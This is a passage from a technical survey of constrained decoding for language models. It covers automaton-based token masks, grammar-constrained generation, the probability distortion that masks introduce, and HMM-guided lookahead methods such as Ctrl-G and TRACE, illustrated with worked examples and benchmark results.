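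Some systems have no winning region, meaning there is no state from which the controller can always keep the system safe. In a 6-litre tank with the same flow rates and wear rule, opening the valve could add 6 litres before the controller may close it, and leaving it closed could eventually empty the tank. The solver detects this before deployment, so the engineer can change the tank or the rules.

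A probabilistic shield gives no warning when every action is likely to be unsafe. If every action has a P(safe|s,a) of 0.01, the formula leaves the policy unchanged, because only the actions' relative safety matters. A threshold on P(safe|s), like the one on Z in an output layer, detects this case.

Small risks add up over a long run, so a policy with a 0.1% chance of a violation at each step has a 63% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps. One remedy is to define safety over the whole run, as *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) does. The method adds information to each state, which the shield uses to restrict the agent's actions. The shield's formal guarantee holds during and after training, but the engineer must know the safety dynamics, meaning how the agent's actions affect the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

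## Masking tokens with automata in language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, choosing each token from a fixed vocabulary of short strings, often words or parts of words. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and Llama 3.1 has about 128,000. At each step, the model gives every token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A token mask sets the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero. The mask works like a preemptive shield for text, and software computes it with an automaton that reads the output so far.

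### Automata as circuits

A finite automaton consists of a finite set of states, an alphabet of symbols, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and symbol, a start state and a set of accepting states. It accepts a text if reading the text from the start state ends in an accepting state. In a deterministic automaton (DFA), a state and a symbol lead to at most one next state. A nondeterministic automaton (NFA) may allow several, and it accepts a text if at least one path ends in an accepting state.

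*Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) uses the example of a five-token vocabulary and a decimal number, defined as a string of digits with at most one point. Two states, both accepting, are enough to enforce this rule.

| State | "A" | "." | "42" | ".2" | "1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No point yet (start) | blocked | go to "point seen" | stay | go to "point seen" | stay |
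| Point seen | blocked | blocked | stay | blocked | stay |

An automaton can read texts of any length, but a circuit has a fixed number of variables. Sun and Meel describe how to unroll an automaton for n steps by making layers numbered 0 to n, putting a copy of each reachable state in each layer, and redirecting every transition to the next layer. Shorter texts also fit if a padding symbol fills the remaining positions.

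The unrolled automaton is a constraint circuit. Each copy of a state is an OR gate with one input per permitted transition, and each input is an AND of "the next token is v" and the gate for the resulting state in the next layer. The circuit is decomposable because one side of each AND concerns the next token and the other side only later ones. It is smooth because every input of an OR gate covers all the remaining positions. If the automaton is a DFA, the circuit is also deterministic, because any two inputs of the same OR gate require different tokens. The circuit's size is at most proportional to n times the number of transitions.

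The usual passes therefore work. With one token left, the number rule allows four tokens if there is no decimal point yet and two if there is. With two tokens left, the start state allows 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12 of the 25 possible sequences. With an NFA, the same passes would count a text once for each accepting path.

### From characters to tokens

Engineers usually write rules as regular expressions over characters, such as [0-9]+ for "one or more digits". Token boundaries don't line up with these patterns. The token ".2" contains a decimal point and a digit, and a model may generate "42" as one token or two.

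Willard and Louf's open-source library, Outlines, solves this by starting from each state of the character automaton and feeding it the characters of each token. If the automaton can read them all, Outlines adds the token to that state's list of allowed tokens. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) states the full condition, that the token must lead to a live state, one from which the automaton can still reach an accepting state. Outlines builds these lists before generation starts, then looks up the current state's list at run time, which takes constant time on average, however long the text is. The library that Willard and Louf compared it with matched the text from the beginning and went through the whole vocabulary at every step. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) treats the conversion from tokens to characters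 as a transducer, an automaton that reads tokens and writes their characters. Combining the transducer with the character automaton gives an automaton over tokens.

Finite automata cannot track unlimited nesting, which occurs in JSON, a common data format where lists can contain other lists. Engineers describe such formats with context-free grammars, whose rules can refer to themselves. A pushdown automaton can process these grammars because it adds a stack to a finite automaton to record the rules that are still open. The stack can grow without limit, so a program can't store a mask for every possible stack.

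Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found in *XGrammar* that whether a token is allowed usually depends only on the top of the stack. Inside a quoted string, for example, the token `cat` is allowed whatever surrounds the string, but `"]` closes the string and then a list, so it is allowed only if the string is inside a list. For JSON and Llama 3.1, only 1,134 tokens depend on the rest of the stack, and checking in advance what can follow each rule reduces this to 120. XGrammar stores whether each of the other tokens is allowed and tests only these few at run time. It works on bytes because some tokens contain only part of a character.

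Preparing a grammar can be slow. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park et al.) reports that existing methods needed tens of minutes for common grammars, and that its own method is 17.71 times as fast. Even seconds are too long for software agents, because each request may offer the model different tools and so need a different grammar. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cut compilation for tool calls from more than a second to about 10 milliseconds. Its engine leaves the text free until the model writes a tag that opens a tool call, then switches to that tool's grammar. It also reuses masks for parts that grammars share. When each request drew 100 tools at random from a pool of 1,908, no complete grammar recurred, but 79.9% of the parts did. In tests, the engine kept the total time for a function call within 6% of unconstrained generation. Serving systems such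 as vLLM and SGLang now include it.

XGrammar-2 gains some of this speed by computing many masks only when the text first reaches the state that needs them. On a large collection of JSON schemas, its optimizations together reduced preparation time from about 5 seconds to 5 milliseconds but raised the time per mask from 46 to 126 microseconds. This trade-off suits a chatbot, but the time for a step now depends on whether its mask is already stored, so an engineer with a strict deadline for each step would rather compute the masks in advance.

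### How masks distort the distribution

Suppose the valve controller is a language model that writes V, H and F in that order, with the same probabilities as before. It opens the valve with probability 0.6, in which case the mask forces the heater off. If the valve stays closed, the controller turns the heater on with probability 0.5, in which case the mask forces the fan on.

| Outcome | Without enforcement | With token masks | Exact conditioning |
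|---|---|---|---|
| Valve open, heater off | 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.536 |
| Valve closed, heater off | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.357 |
| Valve closed, heater and fan on | 0.06 | 0.200 | 0.107 |

The heater runs almost twice as often as it should. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a short derivation. Rescaling after each mask divides an output's original probability by the share of probability that the mask left at each step. When the heater is on, the mask leaves 0.3 at the last step, so the outcome's probability becomes 0.06/0.3 = 0.2. When the valve is open, the mask leaves 0.5 at the second step, which gives 0.30/0.5 = 0.6. When both are off, the mask removes nothing, so the probability stays at 0.2. Probability rises by the largest factor for outputs where the model was most likely to break a rule along the way, which is an undesirable bias in a safety mechanism.

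*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the correct probability of the next token v:

p(v) · h(prefix followed by v) / h(prefix),

where h is the probability that the model, continuing freely, will satisfy the rule. For the valve, h is 0.56 at the start and 0.5 once the valve is open, so the controller should open it with probability 0.6 × 0.5/0.56 = 0.536. A mask replaces h(prefix followed by v) with 1 whenever it is above zero, then rescales. The unrolled circuit could compute h exactly if the tokens were independent. For a language model, exact values are intractable in general, as they were for semantic loss, and one practical remedy is to estimate h with a simpler probabilistic model.

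*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) was the first paper to state the distortion clearly. Its algorithm, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking. It keeps an upper bound on h for every prefix, initially 1, and lowers the bounds as it draws samples. When a sample turns the heater on, the mask removes 0.7 of the next step's probability, so ASAp lowers the bound for that prefix to 0.3. The bound for "valve closed" then falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, its true value. The valve example has so few prefixes that two suitable samples make every bound exact. Text has far more, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that ASAp can take thousands of samples to start converging.

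The problem also occurs with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for a larger one to accept or reject. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the observation to systems that combine speculative decoding with a grammar.

Another correction, sequential Monte Carlo, generates several texts, called particles, in parallel. After each token, the program multiplies each particle's weight by the total probability the model gave to the tokens the mask allowed, then copies particles with high weights and drops those with low ones. In the valve example, the three outcomes have final weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.3. Multiplying these by the outcomes' probabilities under masking, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, restores the original ratio of 0.30 to 0.20 to 0.06. The result is exact only in the limit of many particles.

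### Finishing within the token budget

Every deployed model has a limit on the number of tokens it may write, and an ordinary mask does not account for it. A model writing JSON can keep opening braces because the mask allows each one if some longer text would close them all, but generation may reach the limit before they are closed. This matters only for rules about how a text must end. A text cut off early still obeys a rule that a certain string must never appear.

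Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, write that, to their knowledge, Outlines, XGrammar and the systems behind commercial models all have this fault. Their alternative, globally constrained decoding, permits a token only if the automaton can still reach an accepting state in the steps left. For a budget of n tokens, with shorter texts padded to length n, a backward recursion marks the states from which this is possible:

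- β_n(s) = 1 if s is an accepting state, and 0 otherwise.
- β_{t−1}(s) = 1 if some token leads from s to a state s′ with β_t(s′) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

The forward recursion follows the text as the model writes it:

- α_t(s′, v) = 1 if token v leads to s′ from a state that the automaton could be in after the first t − 1 tokens, and 0 otherwise.

The mask permits token v at step t if some state s′ has both α_t(s′, v) = 1 and β_t(s′) = 1. The backward recursion is the dead-end test on the unrolled circuit, evaluated from the last layer to the first. It does not depend on the text, so it runs once, before generation starts. Dang and colleagues store the transitions as matrices of zeros and ones, which lets a GPU test the whole vocabulary at once.

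For example, suppose a text has at most six tokens, all of them braces, and every opening brace must be closed by the end. Each state records the number of open braces, and β_t is 1 for the states with at most 6 − t open braces. After three opening braces, three steps are left. A fourth would leave four open braces and only two steps to close them, so the mask blocks it and the model has to close a brace at each remaining step.

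The guarantee follows by induction. If β is 1 for the current state, the recursion ensures that some token leads to another state where β is 1, so the mask permits at least one token. After n tokens, β is 1 only for accepting states. If β_0 is 0 for the start state, no text fits the budget, and the program can report this before the model writes anything.

Dang and colleagues tested the method on function calls generated by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a budget of 128 tokens. Each result uses sequential Monte Carlo with the given number of particles.

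| Masking method | JSON valid, 4 particles | JSON valid, 16 particles | Python-like valid, 4 particles | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 1.69 ms |
| Local | 95.26% | 95.40% | 98.12% | 1.83 ms (1.08×) |
| Global | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.86 ms (1.10×) |

Local masking failed on almost 5% of JSON calls, and quadrupling the number of particles barely helped. Global masking removed these failures and added 0.03 milliseconds per token. On database queries, it raised accuracy from 65.4% to 66.8% with four particles but made no improvement with one (59.0% against 59.8%).

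Global masking does not correct the distortion. Every output of the valve controller has exactly three tokens, so the local and global masks are identical and the heater still runs 20% of the time. Forcing an output to end can also be risky. A JSON string can close after any character, so near the limit the mask may turn a half-written file path into a complete but different one. Software might execute the resulting call, whereas it would reject the unfinished call that a local mask leaves.

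### Effects on answer quality

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, for the same prompt and the same preceding reasoning, a mask never lowers the probability of a correct answer that the rule allows. This follows from the division described above, because dividing a probability by numbers no greater than 1 cannot make it smaller. The proof counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. A grader who accepts such answers may still find that the mask made the model less accurate, as developers have long suspected.

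In tests on models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, masking matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and required format stayed the same. The most reliable gains came from masks that used knowledge about the answer, such as that it must have exactly four letters. The largest gain was 17.4%. Masks that forced the model to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but one model's accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 6.6%.

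*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Across six open-weight models tested on science, mathematics and logic questions, asking for a format such as JSON or XML lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it with a mask lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three recent commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, but one of them, gpt-5.4-nano, lost 59 points on mathematics when its provider's system enforced XML.

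*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about what lowers accuracy. On 200 grade-school mathematics problems, asking for JSON had little effect or helped, while the mask lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. These models had their separate reasoning mode switched off. One likely reason for Llama's large loss is that it wrote out some working first when only asked for JSON, which the mask would have blocked. That would be consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' proof, because the lost answers would be ones that the rule forbids.

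The effect varies between models, so a developer has to measure it for the model in use. The most dependable remedy is to let the model reason freely and mask only what follows. Lee and colleagues found that answering in plain text and reformatting in a second pass recovered most of the lost accuracy. This approach suits safety rules about actions because the mask needs to cover only the tool call. It is especially important for small models, because *The Constraint Tax* (2026) finds that their main danger is a wrong answer in a valid format.

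### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with every position blank instead of generating text from left to right. At each step, the model predicts a separate distribution for every position, draws a token from each distribution, keeps some of the tokens and blanks the rest.

Separate masks for each position cannot enforce a rule about how positions combine when a diffusion language model draws each position independently. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, give the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so the masks must allow a point in either position, but independent draws can then produce "..", which is invalid.

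Within a single step, however, the model treats the positions as independent, and the unrolled circuit handles this case exactly. The backward recursion now adds up probabilities instead of recording only whether a valid ending is possible. Suppose there are two positions, each "." or "1" with probability one half. With one position left, the probability of a valid ending is 1 if there is no point yet and 0.5 if there is. At the start, the probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The program therefore draws a point first with probability 0.25/0.75, or one third, and the three valid texts are equally likely. A left-to-right mask would draw ".1" half the time.

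Each draft satisfies the whole rule, so the tokens the program keeps always have at least one valid completion, and the final text is valid too. If the automaton is a DFA, the conditioning is exact at each step, but the whole process is still an approximation because conditioning the model's overall distribution is intractable. An NFA can be far smaller than a DFA, but it gives extra weight to texts with several accepting paths.

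Processing the positions one at a time more than doubled the generation time, from 24.3 to 51.9 seconds per example. Dang and Ermon reduced this to 25.4 seconds by arranging the circuit as a balanced tree. Given the automaton's states at both ends of a stretch of text, the program samples the state in the middle, which makes the two halves independent. A GPU can then process them in parallel, so the number of consecutive steps grows with the logarithm of the text's length. This takes more total arithmetic but makes better use of the hardware.

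The next table shows results for Dream-7B, an open-weight diffusion model. "Greedy" means choosing the most probable tokens.

| Task | Valid without the rule | Correct without the rule | Correct with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls in JSON, greedy | 86.7% | 63.9% | 71.5% |
| Function calls in JSON, random sampling | 31.2% | 22.3% | 69.0% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, greedy | 38.0% | 36.4% | 92.4% |
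| Countdown arithmetic puzzles, greedy | 53.6% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Database queries, greedy | 72.2% | 52.7% | 53.0% |

The Sudoku gain is impressive because the automaton enforces only the layout and the given digits, since checking rows and columns would take an exponentially larger DFA. The Countdown rule requires correct arithmetic that ends at the target number, so every text it accepts is a solution and a score of 100% was guaranteed. For the database queries, the rule corrected the syntax of the 27.8% of outputs that had been invalid, but accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points, so almost all of the repaired queries must still have been wrong.

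## Conditioning a language model on satisfying a constraint later

Exact conditioning, unlike a token mask, multiplies each candidate token's probability by the chance that the finished text will satisfy the rule. Calculating that chance requires a sum over every way the text could continue. With 32 tokens left, GPT-2 has about 10^150 possible continuations. For a model with independent tokens, an automaton makes this sum manageable, because the rest of the calculation is the same for all prefixes that lead to the same state. This doesn't work for a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, because its predictions depend on every earlier token. Two prefixes that lead to the same automaton state can therefore give very different probabilities for what comes next.

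### Predicting the future with a simpler model

*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by using a hidden Markov model (HMM) to compute the chance that the text will satisfy the constraint. The method, called GeLaTo, still takes each token's own probability from the language model, which keeps the text fluent.

An HMM has a hidden state at each position in the text. It picks the first state at random, generates a token with probabilities that depend on that state, picks the next state with probabilities that depend only on the current one, and repeats. Given the current hidden state, the earlier tokens provide no further information about the later ones, so different prefixes can share calculations again.

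The HMM is trained on text sampled from the language model. GeLaTo's HMM had 4,096 hidden states and was trained on 32-token samples from GPT-2 large, with 200,000 new samples in each of 40 rounds. Training maximizes the HMM's probability of these samples, which brings its distribution as close as possible to the language model's. Training doesn't use the rule, so engineers can use the same HMM for every rule they add later.

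### Combining the HMM with an automaton

GeLaTo could only require that certain keywords appear, but its successor, Ctrl-G, accepts any rule expressible as a DFA. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) derive a recurrence over pairs of an HMM state z and a DFA state s. Let F_t(z, s) be the probability that the finished n-token text satisfies the rule, given states z and s after t tokens.

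- F_n(z, s) = 1 if s is an accepting state, and 0 otherwise.
- F_t(z, s) = Σ p(z′ | z) · Σ p(v | z′) · F_{t+1}(z′, δ(s, v)), where the first sum ranges over hidden states z′, the second over tokens v, and δ(s, v) is the DFA's state after it reads v.

In the second line, the HMM moves to z′ and emits v, and the DFA reads v. What happens next depends on the past only through the two resulting states, so F_{t+1} gives the probability of satisfying the constraint from there. This is the backward recursion used for global masks, with probabilities in place of zeros and ones. It also multiplies two compatible circuits, because the unrolled HMM and DFA both split off one token at a time.

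All tokens that take the DFA from s to the same next state share a value of F_{t+1}, so the program adds their probabilities and treats them as one edge. For each of n steps and m edges, it goes through every pair of current and next hidden states. With h hidden states (h no longer stands for a probability, as it did for masks), this takes O(nmh²) operations. For a 32-token text, a DFA with 100 edges and an HMM with 4,096 states, that is about 54 billion operations, which a modern GPU can do in well under a second.

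The table of F values doesn't depend on the text, so the program computes it before generation starts. During generation, the program tracks how probable each hidden state is given the tokens so far. For each candidate token, it updates these probabilities, looks up F for the resulting DFA state, and averages over the hidden states. This average is the HMM's estimate of the chance that the rule will hold.

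### An example with two hidden states

Suppose an agent writes a three-step plan in which each step is either "edit" or "backup", and at least one step must be a backup. The DFA has two states, "no backup yet" and "backed up", and only the second is accepting.

The HMM also has two states, "working" and "finishing". It starts in "working", moves to "finishing" with probability 0.5 at each later step, and then stays there. It emits "backup" with probability 0.1 in "working" and 0.6 in "finishing". F is 1 once the plan contains a backup, and the table gives F for plans without one.

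| Steps written | HMM is working | HMM is finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.35) + 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.63 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 |

Suppose the first step is "edit". If the second step is "backup", the plan is certain to satisfy the rule. If the second step is "edit" again, the HMM is probably still in its working state (0.45/0.65 = 0.69), so the chance of a backup at the last step is 0.69 × 0.35 + 0.31 × 0.6 = 0.43.

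The language model itself would write "backup" with probability 0.2 at each of the two remaining steps. The methods then differ only in the probability they assign to a plan that starts with two edits.

| Method | Chance after a second "edit" | Probability of "backup" at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token mask | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ctrl-G | 0.43 | 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.43) = 0.37 |
| Exact conditioning | 0.2 | 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.56 |

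The HMM overestimates the chance of a later backup, so Ctrl-G removes only about half of the mask's distortion. But all three methods always produce a valid plan, because after two edits a third has probability 0 and the agent has to write "backup".

### The guarantee and the approximation

The generated text satisfies the rule even if the HMM is poor. If no continuation of a token can satisfy the rule, F is 0 for every hidden state, whatever the HMM's parameters, so the token's probability becomes 0. As with a global mask, whenever the estimate is positive, at least one next token keeps it positive, so the text reaches an accepting state within its token budget.

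The program can still be left with no token to write. An HMM might give zero probability to every valid text, perhaps because of rounding. Developers also often discard a language model's less likely tokens before sampling, which could remove all the valid ones. In either case the program needs a fallback, but it does not write a forbidden text.

How closely the output follows the language model's true conditional distribution depends on the HMM. The match is exact only if, at every step, the HMM's estimates of the chance of satisfying the constraint after each candidate token are proportional to the true chances. In the GeLaTo experiments, the generated text improved during training as the HMM fitted GPT-2 better. Sun and Meel prove an error bound for their extension to nondeterministic automata, but the bound is on the distance from a distribution that already uses the HMM's estimates,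 so it doesn't measure how well the HMM imitates the language model.

An HMM trained on general text can also model specialized text poorly. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses Ctrl-G's method to steer a model while it learns to solve mathematics problems. The paper trains its HMM on the model's answers to 2,000 of those problems instead of on unprompted text, and deliberately overfits the HMM to those answers, which improved control. This approach suits training on a fixed set of problems, but a deployed agent would also receive unfamiliar requests.

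### Results on keywords and text editing

The main test for both systems was CommonGen, in which a model is given three to five words, such as "car", "snow" and "drive", and must write a natural sentence that uses them all in any inflected form. BLEU-4 scores a sentence from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human-written sentences. Among the earlier methods, FUDGE trains a neural classifier to predict whether a partial text will satisfy the rule, and A*esque searches for probable sentences that contain the keywords.

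| Method | Language model trained on the task? | All words used | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | yes | 47.0% | 24.6 |
| A*esque | yes | 97.9% | 28.2 |
| GeLaTo | yes | 100% | 34.1 |
| GeLaTo | no | 100% | 29.0 |
| Ctrl-G | no | 100% | 31.5 |

Ctrl-G scores higher than GeLaTo in the last two rows, but it also uses a much larger HMM, with 32,768 hidden states. Ctrl-G's general recurrence runs more efficiently on GPUs than GeLaTo's specialized one.

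A language model trained on the task already favors the keywords in its prompt, so multiplying its prediction by the HMM's estimate would count the rule twice. GeLaTo instead takes a weighted geometric mean of the language model's prediction and the HMM's conditioned prediction, with a weight of 0.3 on the HMM. Forbidden tokens still get probability zero, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. The same double counting probably arises whenever a developer both describes a rule in the prompt and enforces it.

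Zhang and colleagues also applied Ctrl-G to TULU2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to continue stories or fill gaps in them using given phrases, a given number of words, or both. Its output always met these constraints, while GPT-4's did so in 57% of continuations and 36% of insertions. Human raters, who did not know the constraints, gave GPT-4's continuations a higher average score (4.40 out of 5, against 4.08) but preferred Ctrl-G's insertions (3.67 against 3.44). GPT-4 is now an old model, so these results don't show how large the gap would be with current models.

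A smaller experiment applied the rule to make TULU2-7B more likely to use every number in a math problem. On 293 problems where the model had previously left some out, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 28.3%.

The HMM for TULU2-7B has about 2 billion parameters and was trained on 5 million samples. Even a 4,096-state HMM for GPT-2 large has 223 million parameters, most of them token probabilities. *Norm-Q* (2025) presents a method for compressing such HMMs.

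### Correcting the HMM with several texts

Sequential Monte Carlo can correct errors from an HMM just as it can correct errors from a mask. As the number of particles grows, the result approaches the language model's exact conditional distribution even if the HMM is inaccurate, as long as the proposal gives every valid text nonzero probability.

Dang and colleagues draw candidate tokens from a weighted geometric mean of the language model's prediction and the conditioned HMM's. They treat the automaton as a second HMM, whose hidden states are the automaton's edges, and multiply it with the first. If the first HMM has 1,024 hidden states and the automaton has 100 edges, the product has 102,400 states, and one step using its full transition matrix would take about 10 billion operations. Applying the two HMMs' transition matrices one after the other takes about 115 million.

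They tested the method on the same JSON function calls as global masks. The last column compares the time per token with unconstrained generation.

| Proposal | Accuracy, 2 particles | Accuracy, 16 particles | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local mask | 68.2% | 69.7% | 1.08× |
| HMM with 1,024 states | 68.6% | 71.5% | 3.11× |
| HMM with 16,384 states | 69.2% | 71.6% | 10.2× |

With four particles, the larger HMM reached 70.5%, more than the local mask achieved with 16. But with 16 particles the smaller HMM was almost as accurate as the larger one and took less than a third of the time. Preparation took little compute in both cases. Drawing 2 million samples from the language model took about two GPU hours, and training the HMM took between 0.2 and 3 more.

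A global mask guarantees a valid text far more cheaply, and on database queries the 1,024-state HMM added little to it.

| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local mask | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Global mask | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| HMM and automaton | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

With a single particle, nothing corrects the HMM's bias, and accuracy was lowest. The test had only 500 queries, so differences of about a point could be due to chance. An engineer who only needs valid outputs can leave out the HMM.

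### Giving the HMM more context

An HMM carries information about earlier text only through its current hidden state. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li et al., 2026) shows that this information is at most the logarithm of the number of hidden states, which is 12 bits for 4,096 states and 15 bits for 32,768. In practice, a standard HMM's predictions barely change with context. It predicted almost the same next words after "they fired the coach after just one" as it did when "employee" replaced "coach".

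The neural HMM adds a small layer to the language model, which already computes a numerical summary of the text so far at each step. The layer turns this summary into probabilities for the hidden states. The rest of the HMM stays fixed, so the program can still compute the table of F values once. If the network produced a new HMM at every step, the program would have to recompute the table each time, and the total time would grow with the square of the text's length. The guarantee still holds because F is still zero for every token that rules out a valid ending.

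The change reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 10 to 15% over whole continuations and by 60% for the next token. The 12-bit and 15-bit limits still apply because future tokens depend on past tokens only through the hidden state. On CommonGen, every sentence contained all the required words, and BLEU-4 reached 32.1, up from 29.0 for GeLaTo in 2023 and 31.5 for the more recent Ctrl-G.

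### Nested formats

A DFA can enforce nested brackets only up to a fixed depth, and it may need a separate state for every possible stack of open brackets. With two kinds of bracket, there are 65,536 stacks of height 16. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) avoids listing the stacks by combining an HMM directly with a deterministic pushdown automaton.

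The method, PASTA-G, relies on the fact that an automaton must remove the top item of a stack before it can reach the items below. For each type of item, the program computes the probability of removing it in exactly u tokens, for every u and every combination of hidden and automaton states before and after the removal. It then calculates the probability of emptying a whole stack in the remaining tokens by combining these probabilities one item at a time and summing over the ways to divide the tokens among the items. The amount of computation grows polynomially with the text's length instead of exponentially.

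So far this is mainly a theoretical result. Scribner and colleagues tested the method on balanced parentheses with random two-state HMMs, without a language model. For texts of up to ten tokens, its probabilities matched those computed by listing every text. They also report that Ctrl-G's time and memory grew exponentially on the same task, but the comparison is unfair because a DFA for one kind of bracket only has to count the open ones, which takes a small number of states.

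Two obstacles remain before the method can work with a real model. First, the table stores a value for every pair of hidden states and every duration. With 4,096 hidden states and 128 tokens, that is more than 2 billion numbers per type of stack item, even if the automaton has only one state. Second, a language model's tokens often contain parts of several grammar symbols, which Scribner and colleagues leave for later work.

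### Resampling around a draft

A program can also look ahead without an HMM by starting from a complete draft. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) reuses the local approximation from the pseudo-semantic loss but applies it at run time.

1. The language model writes a draft d without any constraint, and the program scores its one-token variants to build the local distribution around it.
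2. An SDD for the rule conditions this distribution exactly, and the program draws a new text y from the result.
3. The program repeats these steps for many drafts, gives each new text a weight, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight.

The weight corrects for the difference between the local distribution and the language model:

weight = p(y) · q_y(d) / (p(d) · q_d(y | rule)),

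where p is the language model's probability, q_d is the local distribution around the draft, and q_y is the one around the new text. The factor q_y(d) is necessary because several drafts can lead to the same text. As with sequential Monte Carlo, the final distribution is exact only in the limit of many samples, but every text the program returns satisfies the rule.

The method needs no HMM, and for some rules an SDD is exponentially smaller than a DFA. Scoring the variants takes the most computation, since a 20-token draft from Llama 3 has more than 2.5 million of them.

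On 12×12 Warcraft maps, the method raised the share of valid paths from 76.6% to 100% and the share of shortest paths from 62.0% to 78.1%. Drawing many unconstrained paths and resampling them produced 84.5% valid paths and 69.1% shortest paths.

With the method, Llama3-8B also solved every Sudoku puzzle in a test where GPT-4o mini solved 44.9%. This is little evidence of the language model's own ability, because a proper Sudoku has only one solution, so a circuit that encodes the rules and the given digits allows no other output.

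A third test banned a list of offensive words. The share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation was 38.3% without the ban, 32.4% with a word-by-word mask and 28.0% with resampling. Both methods kept the listed words out of the text, so resampling probably did better because it considers whole sentences. A mask may block an insult only after the model has written a hostile sentence leading up to it.

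### Replacing the rule with a classifier

Toxicity has no exact definition that an engineer could turn into an automaton. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, therefore keep the HMM but replace the DFA with a learned classifier. It gives each token v a weight w(v) between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that a text is harmless by multiplying the weights of its tokens. This simple form allows the same kind of backward pass:

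E_t(z) = Σ p(z′ | z) · (Σ p(v | z′) · w(v)) · E_{t+1}(z′), with E_n(z) = 1.

E_t(z) is the expected product of the weights of all future tokens. Multiplying it by the weights of the tokens already written and averaging over the hidden states gives the chance that the finished text will be harmless according to the HMM and the classifier.

The experiments measured how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. For GPT-2 large, TRACE reduced this from 25.4% to 2.6%, or to 1.6% with a setting that exaggerates the classifier's judgments. The neural HMM of Yidou-Weng and colleagues reduced it slightly further, to 1.5%. For the newer Gemma-2B, TRACE reduced it from 23% to 2%, or to 3% with an HMM trained on a tenth as many samples. Generation with TRACE took about 10% longer, and training a classifier for a new property took ten seconds or less.

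TRACE cannot guarantee a harmless text. A token with a small positive weight becomes less likely but remains possible, much as a probabilistic shield leaves some probability on dangerous actions. The classifier can also be wrong, because multiplying separate weights ignores how words combine. It penalizes an insulting word by the same factor in a threat and in a sentence that condemns the threat. Weng and colleagues confirm that neural classifiers predict toxicity scores more accurately, but TRACE still beat earlier methods that used them, apparently because its lookahead is more accurate.

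An engineer who also has a hard rule can use both methods in one pass by multiplying p(v | z′) by w(v) in the Ctrl-G recurrence. If all the weights are positive, F is zero for exactly the same tokens as before, so the automaton still enforces the rule. The classifier only changes the relative probabilities of the allowed texts.

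## The cost of making automata deterministic

Ctrl-G needs a DFA, in which each prefix leads to a single state. Engineers usually start from a regular expression. Sun and Meel note that a regular expression with k symbols always has an equivalent NFA with k + 1 states. The smallest equivalent DFA can be exponentially larger.

### When an NFA is enough

A program can run an NFA directly by storing the set of states the text so far could have reached. The global masks of Dang and colleagues already do this. They permit a token if at least one state in the resulting set can still reach an accepting state in time, so they give the same guarantee with an NFA as with a DFA.

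Converting an NFA into a DFA means working out in advance the sets of states the NFA could be in after reading an input, and making each set a single DFA state. An NFA with m states has 2^m sets of states, although many of them may never occur.

Probabilities are harder because a program that adds them up over an NFA's paths may count the same text several times. For example, the earlier rule requires a three-step plan to contain at least one backup. An NFA for this rule has two states, "waiting" and "found". It can stay in "waiting" on any step, but on a backup it may also move to "found", where it stays and accepts. A plan with three backups has three accepting paths. If all eight plans are equally likely, the rule holds with probability 7/8, but the seven valid plans have 12 accepting paths in total, so the sum over paths is 12/8 = 1.5. Rescaling does not help, because the plan with three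 backups would get a probability of 3/12 instead of 1/7.

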